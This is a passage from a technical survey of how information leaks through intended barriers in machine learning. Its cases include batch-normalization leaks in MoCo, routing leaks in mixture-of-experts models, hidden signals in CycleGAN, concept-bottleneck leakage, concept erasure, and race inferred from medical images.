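where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If a batch holds the values 3 and 7, the mean is 5, and anyone who has the 3 and the mean can work out that the other value is 7. In a larger batch the mean no longer reveals any single value, but the layer shifts and scales every example by the same amounts, which leaves a common mark on all of them.

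He, Fan and colleagues (2019) ran into this leak while developing MoCo, the method presented in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*. They took two random crops of each photograph and trained a network to pick out one crop's partner from among many crops of other photographs. They meant the network to find the match by recognising what the crops showed.

The researchers split each batch of 256 photographs across eight processors to save time, and each processor normalized its own 32. Both crops of a photograph were normalized with the same 31 other photographs, which left the same mark on both. The wrong answers came from earlier batches and carried different marks, so a network could match the two crops without recognising anything in them.

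Accuracy on the matching exercise quickly passed 99.9%, but a running check of how well the network's representations classified photographs soon got worse. He and colleagues then shuffled the second crops among the processors before normalization and restored their order afterwards, so that the two crops of a photograph no longer shared a group. This solved the problem, even though the network still used batch normalization. A variant that took its matching crops from stored results of earlier batches never had the problem. Both findings point to the shared statistics as the cause, although nobody read the mark out of the network directly.

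Wu and Johnson (2021), in *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm*, produced the same kind of leak on purpose. They trained an image classifier on batches of 32 that always contained two images from each of 16 classes. The classifier did well on new batches built the same way and badly on randomly chosen ones, because it had learned to use the presence of a second image with the same label.

They also found the leak in Mask R-CNN, an object detector that proposes regions of a photograph and then classifies each one. With one photograph per processor, all the regions in a normalization group came from the same scene and carried information about each other. At test time, the normalization layer used fixed averages from training, so this information was no longer available, and the detector scored 30.7. Shuffling the regions among processors during training raised the score to 41.7, as did normalizing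 across all processors at once. Putting just two photographs on each processor raised it to 40.1.

A tool that traces which examples affect each output, such as the Batch Isolation Checker, would detect this path before training. Designers rarely need to worry about it in standard supervised training, where batches are random and, as Wu and Johnson note, batch normalization works remarkably well.

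### Expert-choice routing in language models

Many large language models are mixtures of experts. Some of their layers contain several small networks, called experts, and a router that scores how well each token suits each expert. Training is inefficient if some experts receive most of the tokens. Expert-choice routing prevents this by giving each expert the same number of tokens from a chunk of text, selecting those that score highest for that expert.

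Suppose an expert has room for only one of two tokens and takes the one with the higher score. If the earlier token scores 5, the expert processes it when the later token scores 3 but not when the later token scores 7. Whether the expert processes the earlier token therefore depends on the later one. The causal mask doesn't prevent this because it restricts only attention, and this information travels through the router.

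Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, calculated how much information this path could carry. Let $N$ be the number of experts, $K$ the average number that process each token, $R=K/N$, and $T$ the number of tokens in the chunk. Each expert selects $RT$ tokens, so the selections in one layer can carry

$$I=\frac{N}{T}\log_2\binom{T}{RT}\;>\;K\log_2\frac{1-R}{R}$$

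bits per token. With 16 experts and an average of two per token, the right-hand side is $2\log_2 7$, or 5.6 bits. Over nine layers that makes just over 50 bits.

The true capacity is higher, because the right-hand side is only a lower bound. As the chunk gets longer, $I$ approaches $N$ times the binary entropy of $R$:

$$N\,H(R)=N\big[-R\log_2 R-(1-R)\log_2(1-R)\big].$$

Here $H(R)$ is 0.544, which gives 8.7 bits per layer and about 78 bits over nine layers. No chunk can exceed that total, and a chunk of 512 tokens already comes within about one bit of it. Identifying the next token in a vocabulary of 32,000 takes only 15 bits.

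Both figures count the possible patterns of selection. They don't measure how much a trained model learns about later tokens, since the selections also depend on the earlier text and on the token itself. To find out whether a model would use the path, Wang and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, in sequences of 2,048 tokens, with different chunk sizes. Training looked normal with chunks of 2,048 or 8,192 tokens, but with chunks of 512 the loss was about 10% lower than normal. In a short chunk each token competes with fewer others, so the next token has more influence on whether an expert selects the current one.

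As a control, they shuffled tokens across the batch before dividing it into chunks. The chunks were just as short, but each token now competed mostly with tokens from unrelated text. The abnormal drop disappeared, so short chunks alone can't explain it.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling*, saw no such drop with chunks of about 2,000 tokens, which fits the earlier result, where the drop appeared only at 512. Their training loss was 2.874 with chunks of about 2,000 and 2.844 with chunks of about 8,000. Their model also did worse in evaluation after training with the smaller chunks, which they attribute to noisy selection rather than to a leak.

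Closing the channel doesn't seem to make models worse. Wang and colleagues choose experts for each token separately and balance the load by adjusting a bias for each expert after every batch. Since the bias depends only on earlier batches, later tokens in the current text can't affect it. Their models did slightly better than models with the usual balancing method (a perplexity of 7.92 against 7.97 for the larger pair). Sun and colleagues give each expert a threshold estimated from previous batches, and the expert processes any token that scores above it. After a warm-up of 4,000 steps with expert choice, each decision is independent of the other tokens. Their largest model reached a loss of 2.620, compared with 2.621 for expert choice with large chunks.

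Expert choice also causes trouble when a model generates text, because the selection depends on later tokens that don't exist yet. *Mixture-of-Depths* (2024) trains the router to predict which tokens would be selected, which worsens the language-modelling objective by 0.2% to 0.3%. This makes generation possible, but the selections during training still depend on later tokens.

### Hidden signals in CycleGAN

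Two networks that train together can develop a channel between them. CycleGAN is a method for translating images from one style to another without matched pairs. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, $F$, turns a photograph $x$ into a map, and another, $G$, turns the map back into a photograph. Training penalises the difference between the original and the reconstruction,

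$$\lVert G(F(x))-x\rVert,$$

and also penalises maps that don't look real. The hope behind this design is that $F$ will record the photograph's contents visibly, as roads and buildings. Details that maps don't show, such as the colour of a roof or the position of a tree, should be lost.

Details that seemed to be missing from the generated maps survived in the reconstructed photographs. In one photograph, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The map showed the roof as solid grey, yet the dots reappeared exactly in the reconstruction. When Chu and colleagues increased the generated map's contrast, they found a faint, fine-grained pattern in areas that had looked empty.

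They then tested whether this pattern carried the missing details. Random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too faint to see, damaged the reconstruction nearly as badly as much stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, which left the fine pattern intact, did little harm. In another test, they pasted a tree into a photograph at two places and recorded how each change altered the map. When they added both alterations to the original map, $G$ drew both trees.

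The two penalties make this outcome likely. Many photographs correspond to the same map, so $G$ can't recover the right one from a map with no hidden signal. Adding a hidden signal satisfies both penalties because the map still looks real and $G$ can reconstruct the photograph. Both networks adapted to this scheme, and $G$ responded to increasingly faint signals as training continued.

Chu and colleagues suggested giving the map an extra channel to hold the missing information, so that $F$ would no longer need to hide it, but left the idea for future work. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023), which uses CycleGAN to generate microscope images of cell nuclei, instead filters out the finest patterns in the generated images. The filter also removes real detail, such as small spots inside the nuclei, so it suits only tasks that don't need that detail.

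### Colour fringes from camera lenses

Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015), in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, found a hidden signal that was already in their photographs, unlike the one the CycleGAN networks created. They gave a network two square patches from the same photograph and trained it to predict which of eight positions around the first patch the second one came from. Someone who recognises a cat's ear and a cat's face can solve this easily, so the researchers expected the task to teach the network about objects. They withheld each patch's position in the photograph from the network.

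The researchers had anticipated some shortcuts. A line running from one patch into the next would reveal how the two fit together, so the researchers left a gap of half a patch between patches and shifted each patch randomly by up to 7 pixels. But when they looked up which patches the network treated as similar, some of the matching patches had nothing in common except their location within the photograph.

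The cause was chromatic aberration. A lens bends different colours by slightly different amounts, and in some cameras this makes the green part of the image a little smaller than the rest. The result is green and magenta fringes whose direction and width depend on their position relative to the centre of the lens. A network that uses these fringes to locate both patches can work out their relative position without recognising what they show.

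To check this, Doersch and colleagues trained a network to predict a patch's absolute position. On the 10% of photographs where it did best, its average error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. They then removed the difference between green and magenta from every pixel, so that a slightly green pixel with red, green and blue values of 100, 130 and 100 became grey, with 110 for all three. The error rose to 0.321, which suggests that colour fringes supplied much of the position information. The network still did better than guessing, but this is harder to interpret because the figure covers only its best photographs, and their content may also have given clues (sky is usually at the top).

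Another remedy was to drop two of the three colour channels at random and replace them with faint noise. The two remedies did about equally well when Doersch and colleagues reused the network for object detection, scoring 45.7 and 46.3. They didn't report a score without either remedy, so the harm from the leak is unknown. *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017) points out that fringes are an imperfect clue because they vary between lenses. It blurs the colours instead of removing them.

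### Average brightness in image generators

The leak in Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, came from a barrier that was almost complete. Since diffusion models generate images from pure noise, the last and noisiest step in training is supposed to hide the image entirely. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed*, found that the input at this step was in fact

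$$x_T = 0.068265\,x_0 + 0.997667\,\epsilon,$$

where $x_0$ is the image and $\epsilon$ is the noise. The noise is nearly 15 times as strong as the image, which is enough to hide any detail. It doesn't hide the average, because random noise mostly cancels out over many values. On a grid of 64 by 64 values, the average of the noise is typically within about 0.016 of zero. An image whose values are all 1 shifts the average by 0.068, more than four times as much.

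The model learned to read the average brightness from this remnant and keep it in its output. During generation there is no remnant, only noise that averages about zero. The model treated that average as a sign of medium brightness, so it produced medium-bright images whatever the prompt, even for "Solid black background". These failures led people to notice that something was wrong.

Lin and colleagues rescaled the noise schedule so that the last step contains no image. They trained one model with this fix and another without it on the same data, and only the fixed model could produce very dark and very bright images. Its score on a standard measure of distance from real images also improved, from 22.96 to 21.66 (lower is better). They also changed three other things, including the step from which generation starts, so the better score is not due to the schedule alone.

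An earlier workaround left the leak open but taught the model to ignore it. During training, it added a random shift to all the noise in a channel, so the channel's average no longer revealed the image's brightness. Lin and colleagues object that this can produce images that are too bright or too dark. Other noise schedules leak much less. The common linear schedule leaves 0.006 of the image at the last step, and the cosine schedule leaves 0.00005. For a later generator, *Improvements to SDXL in NovelAI Diffusion V3* (2024) reports that noise somewhere between 136 and 317 times as strong as the image was enough to stop the model from relying on a leaked average.

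### The outlines of masks

Covering part of an image hides the pixels but can reveal the shape of what was there. The problem came up in tests of attribution methods, which mark the pixels that mattered most to a classifier's decision. A common test removes the marked pixels, fills the gaps with a fixed colour and trains a new classifier on the altered images. If accuracy drops sharply, the marked pixels were important.

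*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) investigated why such tests contradicted each other. One attribution method ranked worst when the testers removed the most important pixels first and best when they removed the least important first. Across eight methods, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.01.

The reason was that a new classifier could learn from the gaps. Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, with no image content. It named the correct class out of ten almost 80% of the time with the most revealing masks, compared with 85% for a network that had the full images. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the image after the gaps have been filled. The information that the filled image gives about the class splits into three parts:

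$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x').$$

The first part is the information the visible pixels add once the mask is known, and the test should measure only this part. The second is the information in the mask alone. The third is the information the mask would still add once the filled image is known. A fixed fill colour makes the mask plainly visible in the image, so the third part is about zero and the test counts everything the mask reveals.

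Their remedy makes the gaps hard to see by replacing each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. The correlation between the two rankings rose to 0.61. Masks in these tests are unusually revealing because the attribution method computes them from the full image and a model that has already classified it. An arbitrary mask, such as a square in a random place, would reveal nothing about the class.

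A mask that follows an object's outline can also help a classifier identify the object, even if the classifier wasn't retrained on masked images. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) covered the main object in photographs with a black or grey patch of the same shape. A classifier may recognise sunglasses, for example, from the shape of the patch covering them. To separate the effect of shape from the effects of colour and lost content, they cut each mask into four pieces and moved the pieces to opposite corners. This destroys the outline but keeps the covered area the same. It can also uncover parts of the object, so they compared the change in accuracy across masking methods instead of treating it as a direct measure of the effect of shape.

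By this comparison, the classifier relied least on shape under layer masking, a method that drops the covered region at every layer and fills in its edge from neighbouring values. Training with grey patches made the classifier more robust to missing content but did not fully stop it from using the outline. It still seemed to recognise sunglasses and megaliths by their silhouettes.

### How often such channels arise

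Case reports can't show how often information barriers fail, because researchers publish leaks when they notice them and nobody counts the training runs that had none. The published cases are also likely to be the conspicuous ones. Researchers get suspicious when a model scores 99.9% on a hard exercise or an image generator can't draw a black square, but they could easily mistake a leak that improved a score by a believable amount for real progress.

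Expert-choice routing, published in 2022, opens a path from later tokens to earlier ones that can go undetected. When Wang and colleagues reported their test of it in 2024, the leak was visible in the training loss only when chunks were a quarter the length of a training sequence. The path was still open at longer chunk sizes, but the training curve did not show whether the model was using it.

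## Measurements of leakage through concept bottlenecks and erased representations

A concept bottleneck is meant to make a model base its decision only on a short list of named concepts. To identify a bird, the first part of the model scores concepts such as "has wings" and "black crown", and the second part predicts the species from those scores alone. A user can read the scores to see why the model chose a species, and can correct a wrong score to change the answer. Much of the research uses CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with labels for 112 concepts.

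The scores are often probabilities, which can carry more information than a yes or no. A model could score "has wings" at 0.91 for every crow and 0.93 for every gull. Both scores mean yes, but the second part of the model can use the difference to identify the species. Steps of 0.0025 between 0.5 and 1 are enough to give each of the 200 species a different score that still means yes. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that standard training rewards each score for predicting its concept but does not penalise it for containing other information.

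### Defining and measuring the leak

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines two kinds of leakage. Let $C_i$ be the true label for a concept, $\hat C_i$ the model's internal value for it and $Y$ the class. Task leakage means that the model's value contains more information about the class than the true label does:

$$I(\hat C_i;Y) > I(C_i;Y).$$

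Inter-concept leakage means that it contains more information about another concept than the true label does:

$$I(\hat C_i;C_j) > I(C_i;C_j).$$

Both can occur in a model that predicts every concept correctly. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) trained models on a task where the class is "yes" if either of two concepts is present. When training put little weight on the concepts, the score for concept 1 strongly predicted both the class and concept 2.

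For example, suppose that each concept is present independently with probability 0.5. The true label for concept 1 then gives 0.31 bits of information about the class and none about concept 2. Suppose also that the model scores concept 1 at 0.9 when it is present, 0.2 when only concept 2 is present and 0.1 when neither is. Rounding the score always gives the correct label for concept 1, but the unrounded score gives 0.81 bits about the class, enough to determine it, and 0.5 bits about concept 2.

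Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, propose a different measure, $I(Y;\hat C\mid C)$. They train one classifier to predict the class from the true concepts and another from the true concepts plus the model's scores, then calculate how much the scores reduce uncertainty about the class. In the two-coin example this measure is zero, because the true concepts already determine the class. It detects only information that the whole concept list lacks, so it can miss a score that no longer represents the concept it is named after. On synthetic data the estimate usually fell as the researchers reduced the leak, but it depended on the choice of classifier and was sometimes negative, which is impossible for true mutual information.

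### Retraining with permuted labels

Another test makes the concept labels useless and checks whether the model can still do its task. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, shuffled the concept labels among the training images, so that a photograph of a truck might get the labels for a frog, and retrained each model on these labels and the correct classes. A model that relies on what its concepts mean should now do no better than chance, so any accuracy above chance is leakage. Chance accuracy is 0.10 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in 10 classes, and 0.01 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

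| Architecture | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 with permuted labels |
|---|---|
| Label-free (continuous concept values) | 0.653 |
| Stochastic (correlated random scores) | 0.050 |
| Hard (yes-or-no concepts) | 0.010 |
| Latent-class (yes-or-no concepts that can depend on each other) | 0.010 |

The label-free model takes its concepts from CLIP, a network that measures how well a text fits an image. It was almost as accurate with meaningless concepts as with real ones. The hard and latent-class models also stayed at or near chance on CIFAR-10.

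The test shows what an architecture can do when its concepts don't help. The same architecture may leak less with real labels, so Park also replaced the concept values of normally trained models with the true ones. This should raise accuracy if a model uses its concepts properly. On CIFAR-10, correcting 50 of the 143 concepts raised the hard model's accuracy from 86.8% to 89.3%. The same correction lowered the label-free model's accuracy from 86.7% to 77.8%, presumably because it overwrote class information in the continuous values.

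### What yes-or-no concepts cure and cost

Rounding every score to yes or no removes the difference between 0.91 and 0.93. Parisini and colleagues hold that a model that rounds its scores this way by definition cannot leak if its two parts are also trained separately. Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier work that did find leakage through yes-or-no concepts, though less than through unrounded scores.

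Separate training matters because, if the two parts train together, the first part can learn to give some wrong answers that help the second. A long list of yes-or-no answers can easily encode this extra information. Identifying one of 200 species takes only 7.6 bits, and the answers for CUB's 112 concepts can carry up to 112 bits.

Even with separate training, a concept predictor's answers can contain more information about the class than the concept labels do. Suppose all birds of one species have a black crown, none of another do, and annotators make random mistakes 10% of the time. A good predictor doesn't reproduce the mistakes, so its yes-or-no answer identifies the species perfectly and gives 1 bit of information, while the labels give 0.53 bits. This counts as task leakage under Espinosa Zarlenga's definition, although the predictor has only learned the concept more accurately than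 the annotators recorded it.

In Park's main comparison, using yes-or-no concepts instead of probabilities lowered accuracy slightly, from 67.5% to 67.3% on CUB, from 69.6% to 68.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 39.3% to 38.0% on CIFAR-100. The latent-class model, which also uses yes-or-no concepts but learns which ones tend to occur together, was more accurate than the model with probabilities on all three datasets.

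The downside is far greater when the concepts contain little information about the task. Almudévar and colleagues trained models to identify an object's shape in simple computer-generated scenes. The concepts were properties such as the object's size and colour, which barely help to identify its shape. They also measured how much information the models' internal values contained about the colours of the floor and wall, which were not on the concept list.

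| Model | Uncertainty about floor and wall colour removed | Shape accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 45.5% | 100% |
| Standard concept bottleneck | 18.1% | 100% |
| Autoregressive bottleneck (yes-or-no concepts) | 18.4% | 29.7% |
| Bottleneck with weak penalty on extra information | 2.5% | 100% |
| Bottleneck with strong penalty | 0.0% | 30.1% |

The standard bottleneck named every shape correctly, which it could not have done from size and colour alone, so the shape itself must have leaked through the concept values. The autoregressive model's internal values held as much colour information, but only the yes-or-no answers could affect its final prediction. With a weak penalty, nearly all the colour information disappeared but the shape still leaked, so a designer who tested only for colour would have wrongly concluded that almost nothing leaked.

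The penalty was much less effective on real photographs. On CIFAR-10, even the strong version reduced the leftover information only from 18.5% to 17.6%, while accuracy fell from 73.8% to 70.5%.

### The argument for keeping some leakage

Concept lists usually leave out something that the task needs. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a model with no leakage must then be inaccurate, and that designers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. Leakage is benign, on this view, if it meets two conditions. The leftover part $R$ of the internal values must supply what the concepts lack,

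$$I(Y;R\mid C)\approx I(Y;X\mid C),$$

where $X$ is the input. The information about each concept must also sit in a known place, so that a user can correct it without destroying the rest.

In one test, Espinosa Zarlenga kept only 22 of CUB's 112 concepts. A strict model used those 22 alone, while a hybrid also had 500 unlabelled values that could carry any information. Training penalised the hybrid for predicting the wrong species when the true concepts replaced its own concept scores. The hybrid reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for the strict model, and its concept scores were about as accurate (an AUC of 0.937, against 0.939 for the strict model). It also responded well to corrections to its concept scores, whereas large hybrids trained without the extra penalty hardly responded at all.

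The hybrid seemed to use the concepts much as the strict model did. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five inputs with the largest weights in each model. On average, the two lists shared 4.3 inputs, compared with 4.5 for two strict models that started from different random weights.

These results show that a leaky model can be accurate and still accept corrections, but they are weaker evidence that a user can understand its decisions. A user who sees the five largest weights learns little about the combined effect of 500 smaller ones, and those unlabelled values are the likely source of most of the 26-point gain. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful and that the strict model offers nothing better.

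The argument does not apply to information that designers withheld on purpose. If they left race off the concept list and race helps to predict the label, the first condition requires the leftover values to preserve whatever race adds to the prediction. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that worries about fairness and privacy are legitimate.

### Linear erasure and the exclusive-or problem

Concept erasure removes one attribute from a network's internal values and keeps everything else. Linear methods protect against linear probes, which guess the attribute from a weighted sum of those values. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) explains that linear erasure is perfect only when every group defined by the attribute has the same average representation. A method called LEACE achieves this with a single formula that has been proved optimal. Afterwards, no linear probe can get a lower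 average loss than one that always gives the same guess.

A nonlinear probe may still succeed. Take four equally likely points, with an attribute $A$ that is 0 when the coordinates match and 1 when they differ:

| Point $(x_1,x_2)$ | Attribute $A$ |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 |

This pattern is called exclusive-or. Both groups average (½, ½), so LEACE changes nothing. Logistic regression, a common linear probe, gives both coordinates a weight of zero and predicts 50% everywhere. But the product $(x_1-\tfrac12)(x_2-\tfrac12)$ is ¼ whenever $A$ is 0 and −¼ whenever $A$ is 1, so a probe that can multiply the coordinates recovers the attribute every time.

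The guarantee covers a probe's average loss but not its accuracy, since a line that cuts off one corner of the square still classifies three of the four points correctly.

### The limits of perfect erasure

Erasure is perfect if no probe of any kind can predict the erased attribute $A$ from the resulting representation $Z$ better than chance, which requires $I(Z;A)=0$. Replacing the whole representation with random numbers would meet this requirement, so the main question is how much other information can be preserved while still meeting it.

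*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* gives an upper bound. The erasure method receives the original representation $X$ but not the attribute, so $Z$ depends on $A$ only through $X$. Therefore

$$I(Z;X)=I(Z;A)+I(Z;X\mid A)=I(Z;X\mid A)\le H(X\mid A),$$

where $H(X\mid A)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains once $A$ is known. In the exclusive-or example, the four points hold 2 bits and the attribute accounts for 1, so at most 1 bit can survive. Keeping only $x_1$ achieves this. It is 0 half the time in both groups, so it reveals nothing about $A$. Keeping more has a price. A representation that retains $u$ bits about $X$ must reveal at least $u-H(X\mid A)$ bits about the attribute.

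The paper proves that perfect erasure is possible if the number of possible representations is finite, no representation occurs in more than one group, and there are more representations than values of the attribute. Its method reaches the upper bound when the groups' probabilities match after relabelling. If one group has two representations with probabilities of 50% each, and the other has two with 90% and 10%, no one-to-one pairing can hide the group. The method then has to assign some representations at random, which loses more information.

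The bound counts every bit equally, so it doesn't measure how well the erased representation will serve a particular task. The probabilities of real representations are also unknown, so the method must estimate them from samples. When the researchers erased gender from word vectors and religion from OpenAI's text embeddings, their method leaked less than the earlier ones they tested, but the proof of zero leakage no longer applied.

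### Nonlinear erasure and its cost

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tested how close existing methods come to complete erasure. They trained several kinds of nonlinear probe on the erased representations from BERT and took the most accurate. These are the percentage points by which that probe still beat chance after the best earlier method:

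| Text and task | Erased attribute | BERT adapted to the task | Original BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media posts, mentions | Race | 12 | 12 |
| Social media posts, sentiment | Race | 13 | 9 |
| Biographies, profession | Gender | 14 | 8 |

The paper's own method, Obliviator, brought the probes close to chance in every case. It trains an encoder to reduce HSIC, a measure of how strongly smooth functions of the representation vary together with functions of the attribute. The product in the exclusive-or example is one such function of the representation. With a suitable choice of functions and unlimited data, HSIC is zero only if the representation and the attribute are independent. Obliviator alternates this training with a step that makes the remaining useful information easier to preserve.

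Here "chance" means the accuracy of always guessing the more common group. A probe can score at chance even when the representation still contains information about the group. Suppose that 70% of people belong to one group, and the erased representation shows whether a person's probability of belonging to it is 55% or 85%. The best guess is that group in both cases, so accuracy stays at 70%, but the representation still contains 0.08 bits of information about group membership.

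Akbari and colleagues also tracked how much task accuracy fell as erasure progressed. Accuracy fell least when Obliviator had the task labels and could protect task-relevant information directly. With those labels, Obliviator removed race from the social media posts data with minimal loss of accuracy. The loss was more noticeable without task labels.

The loss in profession accuracy also depended on the language model. When task labels were used, removing gender from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's representations of the biographies lowered profession accuracy only mildly. With GPT-2, two earlier nonlinear methods reduced profession accuracy to near chance without fully removing gender. Akbari and colleagues conclude that much of the loss comes from how a particular model's representations mix gender with profession, and not necessarily from a real-world link between the two.

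Part of the accuracy loss is unavoidable when the data do contain such a link. In one experiment, the researchers selected posts so that 80% of the happy ones were in African-American English and 80% of the sad ones were in Standard American English. Erasing race then reduced sentiment accuracy more. In data like these, a perfect sentiment prediction would be enough to guess the dialect correctly 80% of the time.

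*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) uses a simpler design. An encoder produces the erased representation, and a decoder must rebuild the original from that representation plus the attribute. Training penalises reconstruction errors and any dependence between the erased representation and the attribute, again measured by HSIC. Since the decoder receives the attribute separately, the encoder does not have to preserve it. In the exclusive-or example, $x_1$ would be a perfect erased representation, because $x_1$ and $A$ together determine $x_2$.

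Simai and colleagues prove that perfect reconstruction and perfect independence together retain exactly $H(X\mid A)$ bits, the most that perfect erasure allows. On the biographies, their method preserved more accuracy in predicting profession than Obliviator at the same level of gender leakage, even though only Obliviator had the task labels. The proof does not guarantee that training will reach either condition. It also assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the attribute, but in the nursing notes sickle cell anaemia is not independent of race. In a simulation, small departures from independence made erasure only slightly worse.

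## Tests of whether models can infer what was withheld

A model can infer withheld information from proxies even when no single proxy is strong. Suppose a clinic deletes every mention of diabetes from the records of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease, but leaves their appointments listed. Of the patients with diabetes, 45% have a yearly eye examination and 45% visit the foot clinic. Of the others, 5% do each. Within each group, the two kinds of appointment are independent.

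An eye examination alone settles little, because 45 patients with diabetes have had one and so have 45 without. For a patient with both appointments, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{diabetes}\mid\text{eye, foot})=\frac{0.1\times0.45^2}{0.1\times0.45^2+0.9\times0.05^2}=0.9.$$

Two clues that each make the deleted diagnosis 50% likely on their own make it 90% likely together. A third clue of the same strength would raise the probability to 99%.

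The second clue helps only because it is independent of the first within each group. If the clinic always booked both appointments together, the foot clinic appointment would add nothing and the probability would stay at 50%. Only about 20 of the 100 patients with diabetes have both appointments, so a model could miss most of the 100 and still identify a few with near certainty, which an average score can hide.

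### Race in medical images

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained ordinary image networks to tell a patient's race from an X-ray, which radiologists have generally assumed nobody can do. They used three sets of chest X-rays, with about 680,000 images from 209,000 patients, and smaller sets of other scans, labelled with the patients' self-reported race. To test whether known differences between groups explained the results, they also trained models on those differences alone.

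| What the model received | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, tested on the same dataset | 0.94–0.99 |
| Chest X-ray, tested on a different dataset | 0.96–0.98 |
| Body-mass index only | 0.52–0.55 |
| Diagnoses only | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build | 0.64–0.65 |
| Mammogram | 0.81 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |

The high scores on other datasets make it unlikely that the networks had learned a quirk of one hospital's equipment. None of the known differences between patients predicts the withheld information nearly as well as the images do. Among patients whose X-rays showed no disease, the AUC was still about 0.94. Clipping the brightest pixels to hide differences in bone density left the AUC at 0.94 to 0.96, although some bone may have remained visible.

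One control did make a large difference. A model trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases had an AUC of only 0.75. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding much of it, which could itself lower the AUC. Still, disease may contribute more than the results from models trained on diagnoses alone suggest.

Degrading the images did not reliably stop models from predicting race either. At 160 by 160 pixels the AUC was still above 0.95, and even at 4 by 4 pixels it was better than chance. Noise lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72. In most cases, models predicted race almost as well from one-ninth of the image as from the whole. Filtering out the coarse structure left pictures that the radiologists on the team could not recognise as X-rays, yet models trained on them still predicted race well. There is therefore no obvious region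 or level of detail that a designer could remove to delete race from an X-ray.

In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) got a very different result with echocardiograms, which are ultrasound videos of the heart. They trained a model on 99,909 videos from Stanford and tested it at a second hospital. The model scored 0.85 at predicting patients' sex but only 0.63 to 0.71 at predicting their race. A simple model given a list of each patient's illnesses but no video scored 0.62 at telling White patients from the rest.

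The researchers then changed the mix of patients in the training data. When half of each racial group was male, the AUC for predicting race was 0.57. The AUC rose towards 0.84, the score for predicting sex, as they skewed the data until all the White patients were men and all the others were women. Skewing the groups by age had the same effect, but skewing the racial mix barely changed how well models predicted sex or age. The video model apparently detected sex, age and similar traits and used them as proxies for race.

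The two studies are compatible because they examined different kinds of scan, and Duffy and colleagues do not extend their conclusion to X-rays. The dispute over confounders matters less to a designer than to a biologist, because any confounder a model can detect is a proxy for race that remains after race is deleted from the record. However, the echocardiogram study shows that an inference based on confounders may fail at a hospital where age, sex and illness are distributed differently.

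### Whether diagnostic models use race

The X-ray networks were trained with race labels, so their success shows that race can be extracted from X-rays. A network trained to diagnose disease might ignore race. But Gichoya and colleagues also found information about race in the internal values of a disease-detection network, and warned that such networks could be using it.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) repeated this test with controls in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. They froze a disease-detection network and trained a new final layer to predict race from its internal values. The AUC for Black patients was 0.78. It was 0.79 for a network trained only on White patients and 0.78 for one trained only on everyday photographs. Even a network with random weights reached 0.67. The test therefore reveals very little about what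 a network learned from diagnosing disease.

A probe that predicts race from a diagnostic network's features can't show that the diagnosis depends on race. Suppose the network's last hidden layer has two features, the diagnosis depends on their sum, and race can be read from their difference. A new output layer could predict race perfectly from these features, even if the sum is independent of the difference.

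Glocker and colleagues looked for stronger evidence in the direction that separates sick from healthy patients in the network's internal values, and saw no clear pattern by race. They also trained a network on race, sex and disease together, and its diagnoses were about as accurate as the first network's. If race had been useful for diagnosis and the first network had lacked it, accuracy should have improved.

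At a single threshold for all patients, the network detected 77% of pleural effusions (fluid around the lungs) in White patients and 71% in Black patients. The gap remained, at 78% and 72%, after the test set was resampled to balance race, age and disease rates. Resampling did remove a disparity in how often the network wrongly labelled patients as healthy, so that disparity seems to have come from the mix of patients. The network's output for effusion also differed statistically between Black and White patients. This could mean that the network uses race, but systematic errors in the training labels could produce the same difference.

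Deleting race from the input is thus a poor guarantee of fairness. Unlike concept erasure, it does nothing about proxies, and it removes the information an auditor needs to compare error rates between groups. Gichoya and colleagues instead recommend that medical image datasets include self-reported race where possible and that developers audit performance by race, sex and age.

### Identity in redacted text

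Proxies can also reveal who a text is about. Date of birth, ZIP code and gender are enough to single out 87% of Americans, according to an estimate from 2000. Language models can now extract details like these from ordinary prose and combine them.

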